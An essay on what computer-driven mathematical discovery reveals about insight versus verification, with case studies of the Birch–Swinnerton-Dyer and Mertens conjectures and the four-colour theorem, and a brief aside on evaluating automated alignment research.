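# What the history of computer-driven mathematical discovery predicts about automated research insight

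## What mathematicians mean by insight, and how it differs from a checked answer

Mathematicians have used computers in research since the 1950s. They compute tables of numbers and look for patterns, give computers lists of cases too long for a person to work through, and lately have had AI systems write entire proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. When a large computation settles a question, people may learn only that the answer is yes. They may also learn why, and the reason may give them a method that works elsewhere.

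A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A proof derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems. A counterexample is a case where the statement fails, and a single one refutes the conjecture.

In a panel discussion published as *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018), the number theorist Bjorn Poonen listed four ways computers can enter this work. People can design computer experiments that suggest or test conjectures; they can reduce a proof to many cases or one large calculation for the machine to carry out; they can write a proof for the machine to check; or the machine can search for the chain of deductions itself. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) reports in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that the last use has become routine, with many mathematicians asking language models to help them prove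 theorems. He complains that the race to settle famous conjectures this way crowds out the other uses.

### What a proof assistant checks

In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), Dierk Schleicher gives two definitions of proof that mathematicians use. Formally, a proof is a sequence of steps that follow from axioms by fixed rules. In practice, it is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Journals publish the second kind, and although hardly anyone expands every step down to the axioms, readers trust that someone could.

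A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The user writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. Rewriting an ordinary statement and proof in such a language is called formalisation. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant in 2026.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 0 − 1 equals 0 because the type has no negative numbers. Someone who writes the odd numbers as 2k − 1, starting at k = 0, will therefore get the sequence 0, 1, 3, 5 and prove a correct theorem about a different sum from the one they intended.

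Schleicher illustrates why checking is worth the trouble with a theorem that Noel Baker published in 1970 about functions of a complex number. Specialists relied on it for about half a century, until Rempe-Gillen noticed that a key step was false and that the simple function e^z + z was a counterexample to that step. The theorem became an open question again, as did the main results of several papers that relied on it, some of them 35 years old. Other mathematicians had adapted and generalised Baker's method, including the flaw, and presumably felt that they understood the argument. Feeling that one has an insight is therefore poor evidence of having one. In the same collection, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors.

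A checker would have caught Baker's mistake, but it would not have given a reason for anything. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, describes this limit with an image borrowed from Henri Poincaré: "A certificate shows that the route is not blocked, and nothing else."

### Thurston, Rota and the demand for ideas

The best-known statement of what is missing came out of a dispute. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticized speculative mathematics in an article that used as one example the work of William Thurston, a Fields medallist who studied three-dimensional spaces. They called it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints", as quoted in *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). Thurston replied the following year.

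Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' work is to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, not to meet a quota of theorems. He compared counting theorems to a mistake beginners make with computers, when they print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the printout wasn't what they wanted. A massive computation had helped to prove the four-colour theorem, and Thurston thought the dispute that followed arose because people wanted to understand the result, not because many seriously doubted it.

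Thurston drew his evidence largely from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved dramatic theorems quickly and wrote them up in a dense style that assumed a good deal of background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Colleagues advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he believed that plenty of good questions remained. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people and explained the background at length. He also did not rush to publish every theorem he could prove, which left room for others, and the field flourished. This is one man's account of two episodes that differed in other ways too. But the theorems were sound in both, so correctness cannot explain why mathematicians left one field and joined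 the other.

Gian-Carlo Rota, a combinatorialist at MIT, said in a conversation with David Sharp printed in Los Alamos Science (1985) that a problem is interesting only when it leads to ideas. By that standard, a correct proof can still disappoint if it gives mathematicians nothing they could use on the next problem.

Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement, and concluded that it would doom mathematics, because new concepts and methods come out of the search for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, build on Rav and hold that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong, for reasons given below. Srivastava (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, written shortly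 after the Riemann hypothesis was settled. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, number theorists would have known that the theorem was true. They would still have had to discover modularity, the link between two apparently unrelated kinds of mathematical object that made the actual proof important and now organizes much of their subject.

Avigad's earlier essay, *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding* (2021), distinguishes conceptual from computational understanding. Conceptual understanding rests on definitions and structures that let people handle complicated material, carry ideas between fields and answer questions the community already cared about. One of Avigad's examples is Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces, which mathematicians have used to prove several results whose statements never mention them. Computational understanding comes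 from search, optimisation and enumeration. One of his examples is packing regular tetrahedra as tightly as possible. Researchers found the densest known packing, which fills 4000/4671 of space (about 85.6%), by adjusting the parameters of a promising family of packings. Nobody knows whether it is optimal, there is little theory behind it, and the fraction has no apparent significance.

The tetrahedra do badly by the conceptual standard, as Avigad says, but he doubts that the standard is permanent. Isaac Newton held that nobody properly understood a geometrical result until it had a purely geometrical proof, and he complained that Descartes's algebra would be nauseating if written out in words. Algebra went on to solve so many problems that mathematicians dropped the objection. They may also drop some of today's complaints about computation within a century.

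### In defence of the bare answer

In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn were courteous about Thurston's essay but not persuaded by it. They wrote that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor make a related complaint about the many writers who quote him. Studies find that mathematicians' opinions are diverse and unstable, so quoting one famous mathematician does not establish what the profession thinks a proof is for.

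Mathematicians disagree about how much computer checking matters. In the collection by Bayer and colleagues, Yuri Matiyasevich predicts that within 25 years journals will refuse to consider a paper without computer-checkable proofs. In the same collection, Efim Zelmanov says that if a program declared a proof correct and he could see no big ideas in it, he would probably keep thinking about the problem "as if a computer blessing did not exist".

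Zelmanov wants the ideas, but other people want to use the theorem. Thurston conceded that mathematicians sometimes need a validated result only so that they can quote it and rely on it, and Baker's readers would have been better off with a trustworthy yes or no. An answer also redirects effort, because nobody spends years trying to prove a statement with a known counterexample. Weatherall and Wolfson overreach here, because an answer without an explanation still has some value, though less than an explained one.

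A harder difficulty is that whether a proof gives insight depends on who is reading it and when. In *Motivated proofs* (2020), whether a reader can identify the idea behind a step is defined relative to that reader's mathematical background. At a summer workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain parts of one proof to the topologists in two minutes while the analysts needed an hour, and that with other parts it was the other way round. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, adds that the same person can get different things from the same article at different times.

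### Three tests

Other people can check for signs of insight. One sign is that someone who knows the field can explain to a colleague why a result holds in a few minutes, or in an hour's talk. Thurston observed that specialists often manage this even for significant theorems. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) discusses a related idea, Ludwig Wittgenstein's concern that a proof be surveyable, which he tied to the ability to reproduce it. A second sign is that the method has solved other problems. A third is that the supposed reason gives correct answers in cases that nobody had yet worked out.

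Gamburd reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers applies a different test. Gowers asks for methods that are surprising at first but with hindsight "come to seem beautiful and natural". This may be closer to what mathematicians value, but two mathematicians can disagree about what seems natural and have no way to settle it.

Adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16, which are the squares. A program can confirm the pattern for the first million totals almost at once, but this shows only that the pattern holds that far. A long run of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41, which is not prime.

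Now arrange the odd numbers as layers of a square, with each digit showing the layer that its position belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 positions. The pattern continues for every size of square because extending the side from k to k + 1 adds k positions down one edge, k along the other and one at the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number.

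Picturing each odd number as a layer added to a square also helps with other problems. For example, 7, 9 and 11 are the fourth, fifth and sixth odd numbers, so they fill the gap between a square of side 3 and a square of side 6, and their sum is 36 − 9 = 27. The same idea works for cubes. Adding a layer to a cube of side k takes 3k² + 3k + 1 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³, or 64. A table of a million sums of odd numbers doesn't help with cubes.

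A proof assistant can certify the original pattern for every n from a few lines of algebra, whose central step is n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A reader at ease with algebra will see the picture in that equation, so a certified proof can also give insight. Other readers will learn only that the program accepted the proof. In a proof of many thousands of lines, it is hard to find which lines, if any, explain why the result is true.

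Insight is understanding why a result holds, and the evidence for it is a short explanation, reuse or a correct prediction. If people know that a statement is true but nobody has learned why, the outcome is verification only. Noise is output that is trivial, false, already known or too plentiful to sort. These labels can change as people digest a result, which means shortening its proof, explaining it and generalizing it. Digestion can be slow. Srivastava describes a family of algebras that William Leavitt constructed in 1962, in which one copy of the algebra has the same structure as several copies side by side. Mathematicians took about four decades to recognize them as the simplest members of a much larger family, which has one algebra for every network of points and arrows. Many of an algebra's properties can be read from its network. People have not had that long to digest a recent result,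 so a low mark for reuse should count against it less.

The same question arises in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Automating it means having AI agents propose, run and evaluate the experiments. Suppose a test shows that a model lies less often after an agent changes its training. Developers also need to know whether the change will work on the next model, or in situations the test left out, and for that they need some idea of why it worked. They can ask for a short explanation, try the method on a different fault, and check whether the explanation correctly predicts, in advance, how another model will behave once trained that way. Unlike mathematicians, they can't fall back on a proof assistant, because none can certify that a model is honest.

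## Tables of numbers: the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Mertens conjecture

Two well-known conjectures in number theory began as patterns in tables. Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, young mathematicians at Cambridge, computed their table on the university's EDSAC 2 computer between 1958 and 1962. Number theorists have built on the resulting conjecture ever since. Franz Mertens published the other conjecture in 1897, after checking the first 10,000 cases. It is false, although computers have since confirmed it for every number up to 10^16.

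### Counting points on elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, apart from a few degenerate choices of a and b. Number theorists look for its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A straight line through two rational points generally meets the curve at a third, so known points can be used to find new ones. On y² = x³ − 2x, for example, the line y = x passes through (0, 0) and (2, 2) and meets the curve again at (−1, −1). The tangent at (2, 2) meets the curve again at (9/4, 21/8), and continuing in this way gives infinitely many rational points.

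The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce infinite families of this kind. The curve y² = x³ − 2x has rank 1, while y² = x³ − x has rank 0 because its only rational points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and the "point at infinity" that every elliptic curve has. Louis Mordell proved that the rank is always finite, but *The Work of John Tate* (2012) notes that no algorithm had been proved to compute it for every curve.

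Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier. x and y each range over the remainders 0 to p − 1, and a pair counts as a solution if the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. N_p is the number of such pairs, plus one for the point at infinity, and it averages about p + 1.

When p = 5, the squares are 0, 1 and 4. On y² = x³ − x, the right-hand side is 0 when x is 0, 1 or 4, which gives one point each. When x = 2 it is 1, and when x = 3 it is 4, which gives two points each. With the point at infinity, N_5 = 8. On y² = x³ − 2x, x = 0 gives one point and each of the other four values gives two, so N_5 = 10 with the point at infinity. The table adds a third curve and leaves out p = 2, where all three degenerate.

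| Curve | Rank | N_3 | N_5 | N_7 | Product of N_p/p up to 7 | Product up to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² = x³ − x | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| y² = x³ − 2x | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3.05 | 5.42 |
| y² = x³ + 23x | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3.05 | 1.20 |

The first three primes do not distinguish rank 1 from rank 0, since the last two rows agree at all of them. At 3 and 7, N_p is p + 1 for every curve of this form, because both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. For such primes, −1 is not a square modulo p. Changing x to −x reverses the sign of the right-hand side, so exactly one of the two values is a square unless both are zero. Either way, each pair x and −x contributes two points. The product up to 17 does separate the ranks, but a single product is weak evidence of a curve's rank, because products for different curves of the same rank settle at different levels. Larger primes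 help only slowly, because N_p never differs from p + 1 by more than 2√p. For a prime near 1,000, the factor N_p/p is within about 7% of 1.

### What theory told them to compute

Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had theoretical reasons to study the product of N_p/p. Carl Ludwig Siegel had shown, for quadratic equations in several variables, that multiplying together counts for the separate primes gives a suitably averaged count of whole-number solutions. Thomas Hales reports in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that related quantities in Siegel's work led the two to estimate their product. *Remarks on the Birch-Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture* (2017) gives a simpler reason, which is that a curve of high rank has many rational points and so should tend to have more solutions modulo p. This is only a heuristic, since infinitely many rational points can reduce to the same few solutions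 modulo p.

According to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer counted points modulo primes on the curves y² = x³ − dx for five values of d where the rank was already known. Birch noticed a pattern in the results of Swinnerton-Dyer's programs once each count was divided by its prime. The product of these ratios over primes up to x grew like C(log x)^r, where r is the rank and C is a constant that depends on the curve.

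Although log x grows slowly, it triples between x = 10 and x = 1,000, which is enough to distinguish the ranks. Over that range, apart from fluctuations, the product should stay level for rank 0, triple for rank 1 and grow ninefold for rank 2. The ranks were known beforehand, so a rank 2 curve whose product stayed level would have been evidence against the pattern.

### From the product to an L-function

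To state the pattern in its modern form, write N_p = p + 1 − a_p, so that a_p measures how far the count falls below average. The curve's L-function, L(E, s), is a product over all primes with the factor

1 / (1 − a_p p^(−s) + p^(1−2s))

at every prime where the curve does not degenerate. At s = 1 this factor becomes 1/(1 − a_p/p + 1/p), which is p/N_p. L(E, 1) therefore looks like the reciprocal of the product computed on EDSAC 2. If that product grows without limit, L(E, s) should be zero at s = 1, and faster growth suggests a zero of higher order. A zero of order r means that the function behaves like a constant times (s − 1)^r nearby. The Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture states that the order of the zero at s = 1, called the analytic rank, equals the rank.

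Substituting s = 1 into the infinite product is not justified, because the product is only guaranteed to converge for s above 3/2, and the function's value at s = 1 comes from extending it beyond that region. Dorian Goldfeld showed in 1982 what the original pattern would imply if true. *Towards the Deep Riemann Hypothesis for GLₙ* (2022) gives the resulting constant, which differs by a factor of √2 from the one the substitution gives. For y² = x³ − x, L(E, 1) is about 0.6555, so the product should settle near √2/0.6555, or 2.16. It was 2.44 after p = 7 and 1.54 after p = 17.

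Goldfeld also proved that the original pattern implies both the modern conjecture and a version of the Riemann hypothesis for L(E, s). This version is separate from the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function, which was proved in November 2026. Nobody knows whether the modern conjecture implies the original pattern, even assuming the version for L(E, s). *Products of point counts of higher genus curves over finite fields* (2026) therefore describes the pattern as deeper than the modern conjecture, and proposes a similar law for more complicated curves.

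A second part of the conjecture predicts the constant that multiplies (s − 1)^r. The formula combines, among other things, the curve's real period (an integral along the curve), the number of rational points of finite order, and the size of the Tate–Shafarevich group. This group measures how often related equations pass every test modulo primes and over the real numbers yet have no rational solution. If the group has size 1, the formula gives 5.244 × 2/16 = 0.6555 for y² = x³ − x. A guess about only the growth of the product could not have predicted this value.

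### What the pattern has led to

John Tate extended the conjecture to abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. In 1988 Victor Kolyvagin completed the proof that the rank and analytic rank agree whenever the analytic rank is 0 or 1, as *A p-part Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Formula over Totally Imaginary Quadratic Extension* (2026) recounts. The exact formula is harder to prove. In *Proving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for specific elliptic curves* (2010), Miller proved it with computer assistance for 16,714 of the 16,725 curves of analytic rank 0 or 1 with conductor below 5,000. The conductor is a whole number that encodes where a curve degenerates.

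The conjecture also bears on the old question of which numbers n can be the area of a right triangle with rational sides. Such a triangle exists exactly when the curve y² = x³ − n²x has positive rank. The first curve in the table is the case n = 1, and its rank is 0, so no such triangle has area 1. *Introduction to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Conjecture* (2026) explains that, if the conjecture is true, the analytic rank determines whether such a triangle exists for each n. Much later, researchers using machine learning found another pattern in the numbers a_p, known as murmurations.

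The EDSAC 2 tables therefore led to insight by the standards of reuse and correct prediction, but explanation has come more slowly. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an internal model that goes beyond the earlier results. It appeared with several hundred others, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing or the equivalent, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The theorem concerns curves whose Selmer group has corank 0 or 1 at some prime. For these curves, the rank and analytic rank agree, the Tate–Shafarevich group is finite, and the exact formula holds. Selmer groups are built from conditions that can be checked one prime at a time, and the corank equals the rank unless part of the Tate–Shafarevich group is infinite.

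Chen (2026), in *On the algebraic and analytic ranks of the twin-prime elliptic curve y² = x(x−2)(x−p)*, used the theorem the next day, stating it as an explicit hypothesis. Both p and p − 2 are prime. The theorem gives the rank and the exact formula when p leaves remainder 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8. When the remainder is 1, the corank may be 2, and the theorem does not apply.

The general Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture was still open in December 2026. In September, Bischoff's *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?* had ranked it first among the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by how likely experts thought AI was to resolve them, but the Riemann hypothesis was resolved first. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reviewed recent progress in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The update discussed the Riemann hypothesis and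 the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, but mentioned no solution to the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

Far larger searches for elliptic curves of high rank have so far produced records but no new law. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that AI-assisted searches have gone through about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32, which means each has at least 32 independent rational points. The searches all rely on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, sees no hint that anyone has a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. Naccarato (2026) points out in *On elliptic curves with prescribed analytic rank at least 2* that, for any number above 3, mathematicians cannot prove that even one curve has exactly that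 analytic rank.

### Mertens's bound

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Mertens studied the running total M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x). The first ten terms are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and Mertens conjectured that |M(x)| stays below √x for every x above 1.

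Thomas Stieltjes had made the same conjecture in 1885, in a letter to Charles Hermite. He also claimed to have proved the weaker statement that M(x)/√x stays within fixed limits. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that he never published a proof and that nobody found one among his papers. Either statement would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to saying that M(x) grows no faster than x^(1/2 + ε) for any positive ε. The hypothesis has now been proved, so this bound is true. Mertens's false bound is stronger by less than any fixed power of x, so a table is unlikely to distinguish the two.

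Longer tables led to bolder guesses. Robert von Sterneck computed M(n) up to five million and proposed that |M(n)| stays below half of √n once n passes 200. *On proving an Inequality of Ramanujan using Explicit Order Estimates* (2024) gives a counterexample at n = 7,766,842,813, where M(n) is 50,286 and half the square root is about 44,065. Mertens's own bound held for every x up to 10^16, the range Hurst (2016) calculated in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*. Between x = 32 and the end of that range, |M(x)|/√x never rises above 0.571. The ratio had already come within a thousandth of this at the counterexample to von Sterneck's conjecture, so extending the table more than a millionfold past that point brought it little or no closer to 1.

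### A disproof without a counterexample

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding a value of x at which it fails. They could assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that the zeros of the zeta function are simple, meaning that none is repeated, because the conjecture implies both and would be false if either were false. Under these assumptions, M(x)/√x is approximately a sum of waves in log x, one for each zero above the real axis. The height of each zero determines the frequency of its wave.

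The slowest wave comes from the first zero, at height 14.13, and its crests are only about 0.18 high. To push the total above 1, many waves must crest at nearly the same value of log x. Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search for such a value into a search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Short vectors correspond to good alignments of the waves, and a then-recent algorithm of Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász could find them efficiently.

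To avoid handling infinitely many waves, they used a weighted average of M(x)/√x over nearby values of log x, chosen so that only finitely many zeros contribute. The corresponding finite sum reached 1.06 at one alignment of the waves and −1.009 at another. Waves of this kind return close to any alignment repeatedly, at ever larger x. If the average reaches about 1.06, the ratio itself must reach at least that somewhere nearby, so the conjecture fails infinitely often. Hurst used similar techniques to widen the two values to 1.826 and −1.838. Stieltjes claimed that the ratio is bounded. Most experts think it is not, but the question remains open.

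János Pintz later proved a theorem that turns such calculations into an upper bound on the smallest counterexample. Applied to the 1985 data, it gives exp(3.21 × 10^64), where exp(y) means e^y. Rozmarynowycz and Kim (2023), in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered the bound to exp(1.017 × 10^29) on a laptop. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) lowered it further, to about exp(1.96 × 10^19). That number has roughly 8.5 × 10^18 digits, while the last value in Hurst's table has 17 digits.

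A numerical study by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune suggested that the first failure would come near exp(5.15 × 10^23). The 2025 limit is far below that, so this extrapolation was also wrong.

### How slow growth hides a failure

A table up to 10^16 is short on a logarithmic scale. The slowest wave in M(x)/√x repeats each time x grows by a factor of about 1.56, so the table covers only about 83 repetitions. Multiplying x by a thousand adds about 16 more. A counterexample to the Mertens conjecture requires many waves to line up, so a few dozen more repetitions are unlikely to include one.

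If you toss a coin n times, adding 1 for each head and subtracting 1 for each tail, the total is typically around √n in size. Its record values grow like √(2n log log n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) compares M(x) with such a random walk. The comparison is imperfect, since M(x) has stayed closer to zero than a typical walk. It still gives a reason to expect fluctuations of around √x, but none to expect that |M(x)| will always stay below √x.

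The factor log log x is almost impossible to see in a table because it grows so slowly that it looks like a constant over any range a computer can work through. It is about 3.6 at x = 10^16, and x would need more than 9,500 digits for log log x to reach 10.

Albert Ingham gave a theoretical reason to doubt Mertens's bound in 1942, long before it was disproved. He showed that M(x)/√x is unbounded unless the heights of the zeta function's zeros satisfy special numerical relations, which nobody had a reason to expect. The bound would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which was a reason to want it to be true but not evidence that it was.

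Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer were better placed than Mertens because they had a reason to expect this particular product to reflect the rank, and their table covered a long enough range to reveal a wrong guess about its growth. But their heuristic argument misses a factor of √2, and their table could not have ruled out a departure from the law at enormous x. The modern conjecture is credible largely because people have proved it for analytic ranks 0 and 1. A table up to 10^16 would probably have looked the same whether Mertens's conjecture was true or false, so its agreement with the conjecture was very weak evidence.

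Direct computation can find some counterexamples. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every n from 2 up, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. A search that far is too long to do by hand but easy for a modern computer. Without some theory, nobody could have predicted that the pattern Pólya asked about would fail there while Mertens's would hold past 10^16.

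A table becomes part of a proof when a theorem covers everything beyond the table. In the panel discussion by Davenport and colleagues, Harald Helfgott describes the sum m(x) = μ(1)/1 + μ(2)/2 + … + μ(x)/x. He spent a couple of weeks on an ordinary PC confirming that |m(x)| is at most √(2/x) for every x up to 10^14. If a standard conjecture holds, this bound must eventually fail, much as Mertens's did. Helfgott doesn't need it to hold beyond 10^14, because Olivier Ramaré had proved a weaker bound for every x from 96,955 up, and the two together give a result valid for all x.

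## Exhaustive search: the four-colour theorem, SAT solvers and the Robbins problem

Checking a finite list of cases proves a general theorem if people can show that the list covers every possibility. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did this for the four-colour theorem in 1976, using 1,200 hours of calculation on an IBM computer, according to the obituary *Kenneth Appel dies, used computer on map question* (2013). The theorem, which Francis Guthrie conjectured in 1852, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border get different colours.

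### How Appel and Haken's proof works

A map can be represented as a graph with a dot, or vertex, for each country and an edge between two vertices whose countries share a border. This graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Adding edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, the planar graphs in which every face is a triangle. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

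Suppose the theorem is false. Among the triangulations that need more than four colours, choose one with the fewest vertices. This is a minimal counterexample, and four colours are enough for every smaller planar graph. The counterexample can't have a vertex of degree 3, because you could remove that vertex, colour the rest with four colours, then put the vertex back and give it a colour its three neighbours don't use.

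The degree 4 case uses a trick that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. The difficult case is when the four neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the removed vertex. The vertices you can reach from the red neighbour through red and green vertices alone form a chain. If this chain misses the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red for the removed vertex. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain frees blue.

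A configuration is a small patch of a triangulation with specified degrees. It is reducible if we can show that no minimal counterexample contains it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no minimal counterexample can exist, which proves the theorem.

Kempe thought he had such a set. If each vertex is given a charge of 6 minus its degree, Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, implies that the charges in any triangulation add up to 12. Some vertex must therefore have a positive charge, which means its degree is 5 or less. Kempe's argument for degree 5 contained a mistake, which Percy Heawood found 11 years later. Mathematicians had to replace the single vertex of degree 5 with larger configurations.

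Heinrich Heesch developed a method called discharging for finding unavoidable sets of configurations. Rules move charge between nearby vertices without changing the positive total, so some vertex still has positive charge at the end. The next step is to show that positive charge can remain only near a configuration in the set.

A small example is Paul Wernicke's 1904 result that if every degree is at least 5, some vertex of degree 5 is next to one of degree 5 or 6. Suppose instead that no vertex of degree 5 is next to one of degree 5 or 6. Each vertex of degree 5 has charge 1 and sends a fifth of it to each neighbour, which leaves it with nothing. Vertices of degree 6 start with no charge and receive none. A vertex of degree d, where d is 7 or more, starts with 6 − d. Its consecutive neighbours are joined to each other, so at most half of its neighbours have degree 5, and it ends with at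 most 6 − d + d/10, which is negative. No vertex ends with positive charge, so the total can't be 12, and the supposition is false.

Nobody could show that those two pairs are reducible. Appel and Haken needed much larger configurations and 487 discharging rules, and they left human readers to check this part. Their computer tested reducibility. For each configuration, a program marked every colouring of the surrounding ring of vertices that extends to the vertices inside. It then marked any colouring that a Kempe swap could always turn into a marked one, whatever the rest of the graph looked like, and repeated this until nothing changed. If every colouring ends up marked, the configuration is D-reducible. For configurations that failed, a second test replaced them with something smaller before colouring the rest. A ring of 14 vertices, the largest that Appel and Haken used, has 4,782,972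 colourings.

*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the number of configurations as 1,936, while *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,482 for the version that Appel and Haken published as a book in 1989.

In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and two other graph theorists set out to convince themselves that the four-colour theorem was true. They began by reading the original proof but soon gave up, according to their paper *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996). To check reducibility alone, they would have had to type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. Instead, they made their own proof using the same strategy, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They wrote the longest part of the discharging argument, about 13,000 lines, in a form that a computer could check in minutes.

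Georges Gonthier later checked the proof with a proof assistant and published an account in 2008. Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1* that a computer still does the checking, but it uses general-purpose proof software. Readers no longer have to trust programs written for this one theorem.

### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and see that it is right. No mathematician had done this for the reducibility calculations. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem was relying on a kind of experiment and changing what the word "proof" means.

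Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people recognise a proof and doesn't make it one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that trust in whoever or whatever does a calculation rests on experience. Robertson and colleagues argued that the chance of the same computer error appearing on every machine and compiler was "infinitesimally small" compared with the chance of a human error in checking as many cases. They conceded that a program is much harder to verify than a written proof of the same length.

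Later evidence supports the replies. Within a few years Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the discharging procedure, the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people were meant to check by hand. Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989. Independent programs have since repeated the reducibility calculations, and Gonthier's check covers both those calculations and the discharging procedure.

Thurston's separate complaint, that people had wanted to understand the result, has lasted better. Haken seems to have been untroubled by the gap. Gamburd reports that Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" But two years after the 1996 proof appeared, its co-author Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". He may have had the discharging rules in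 mind. Robertson and colleagues could see some system in the first nine of their 32 rules, but they had found the others by trial and error.

The strategy takes only a few minutes to explain to a colleague, but nobody can explain as briefly why this list of rules and configurations succeeds. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) describes how Haken could look at a small graph and almost always tell at once whether it was reducible, although the computer took a long time to decide. He could predict new cases, but that skill falls short of explaining why four colours are enough.

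### Faster colouring

The proof strategy also gives a method for colouring a graph. You find a reducible configuration, remove it, colour what is left by the same method, and then use Kempe swaps to put the configuration back. For a graph with n vertices, Appel and Haken's version takes time proportional to n⁴. The 1996 proof cut this to n².

Both proofs guarantee only one reducible configuration at a time, or else a short cycle that allows a similar reduction. Inoue and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of separate places where a triangulation can be reduced grows in proportion to its size. They can therefore remove a fixed fraction of the vertices at each stage, which cuts the running time to n log n. Their main new idea is that reducible configurations or short cycles also occur in large flat regions, where the charge is zero everywhere after discharging. Suitable triangulations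 of other surfaces also have such regions, so the idea may help with colouring problems beyond the plane.

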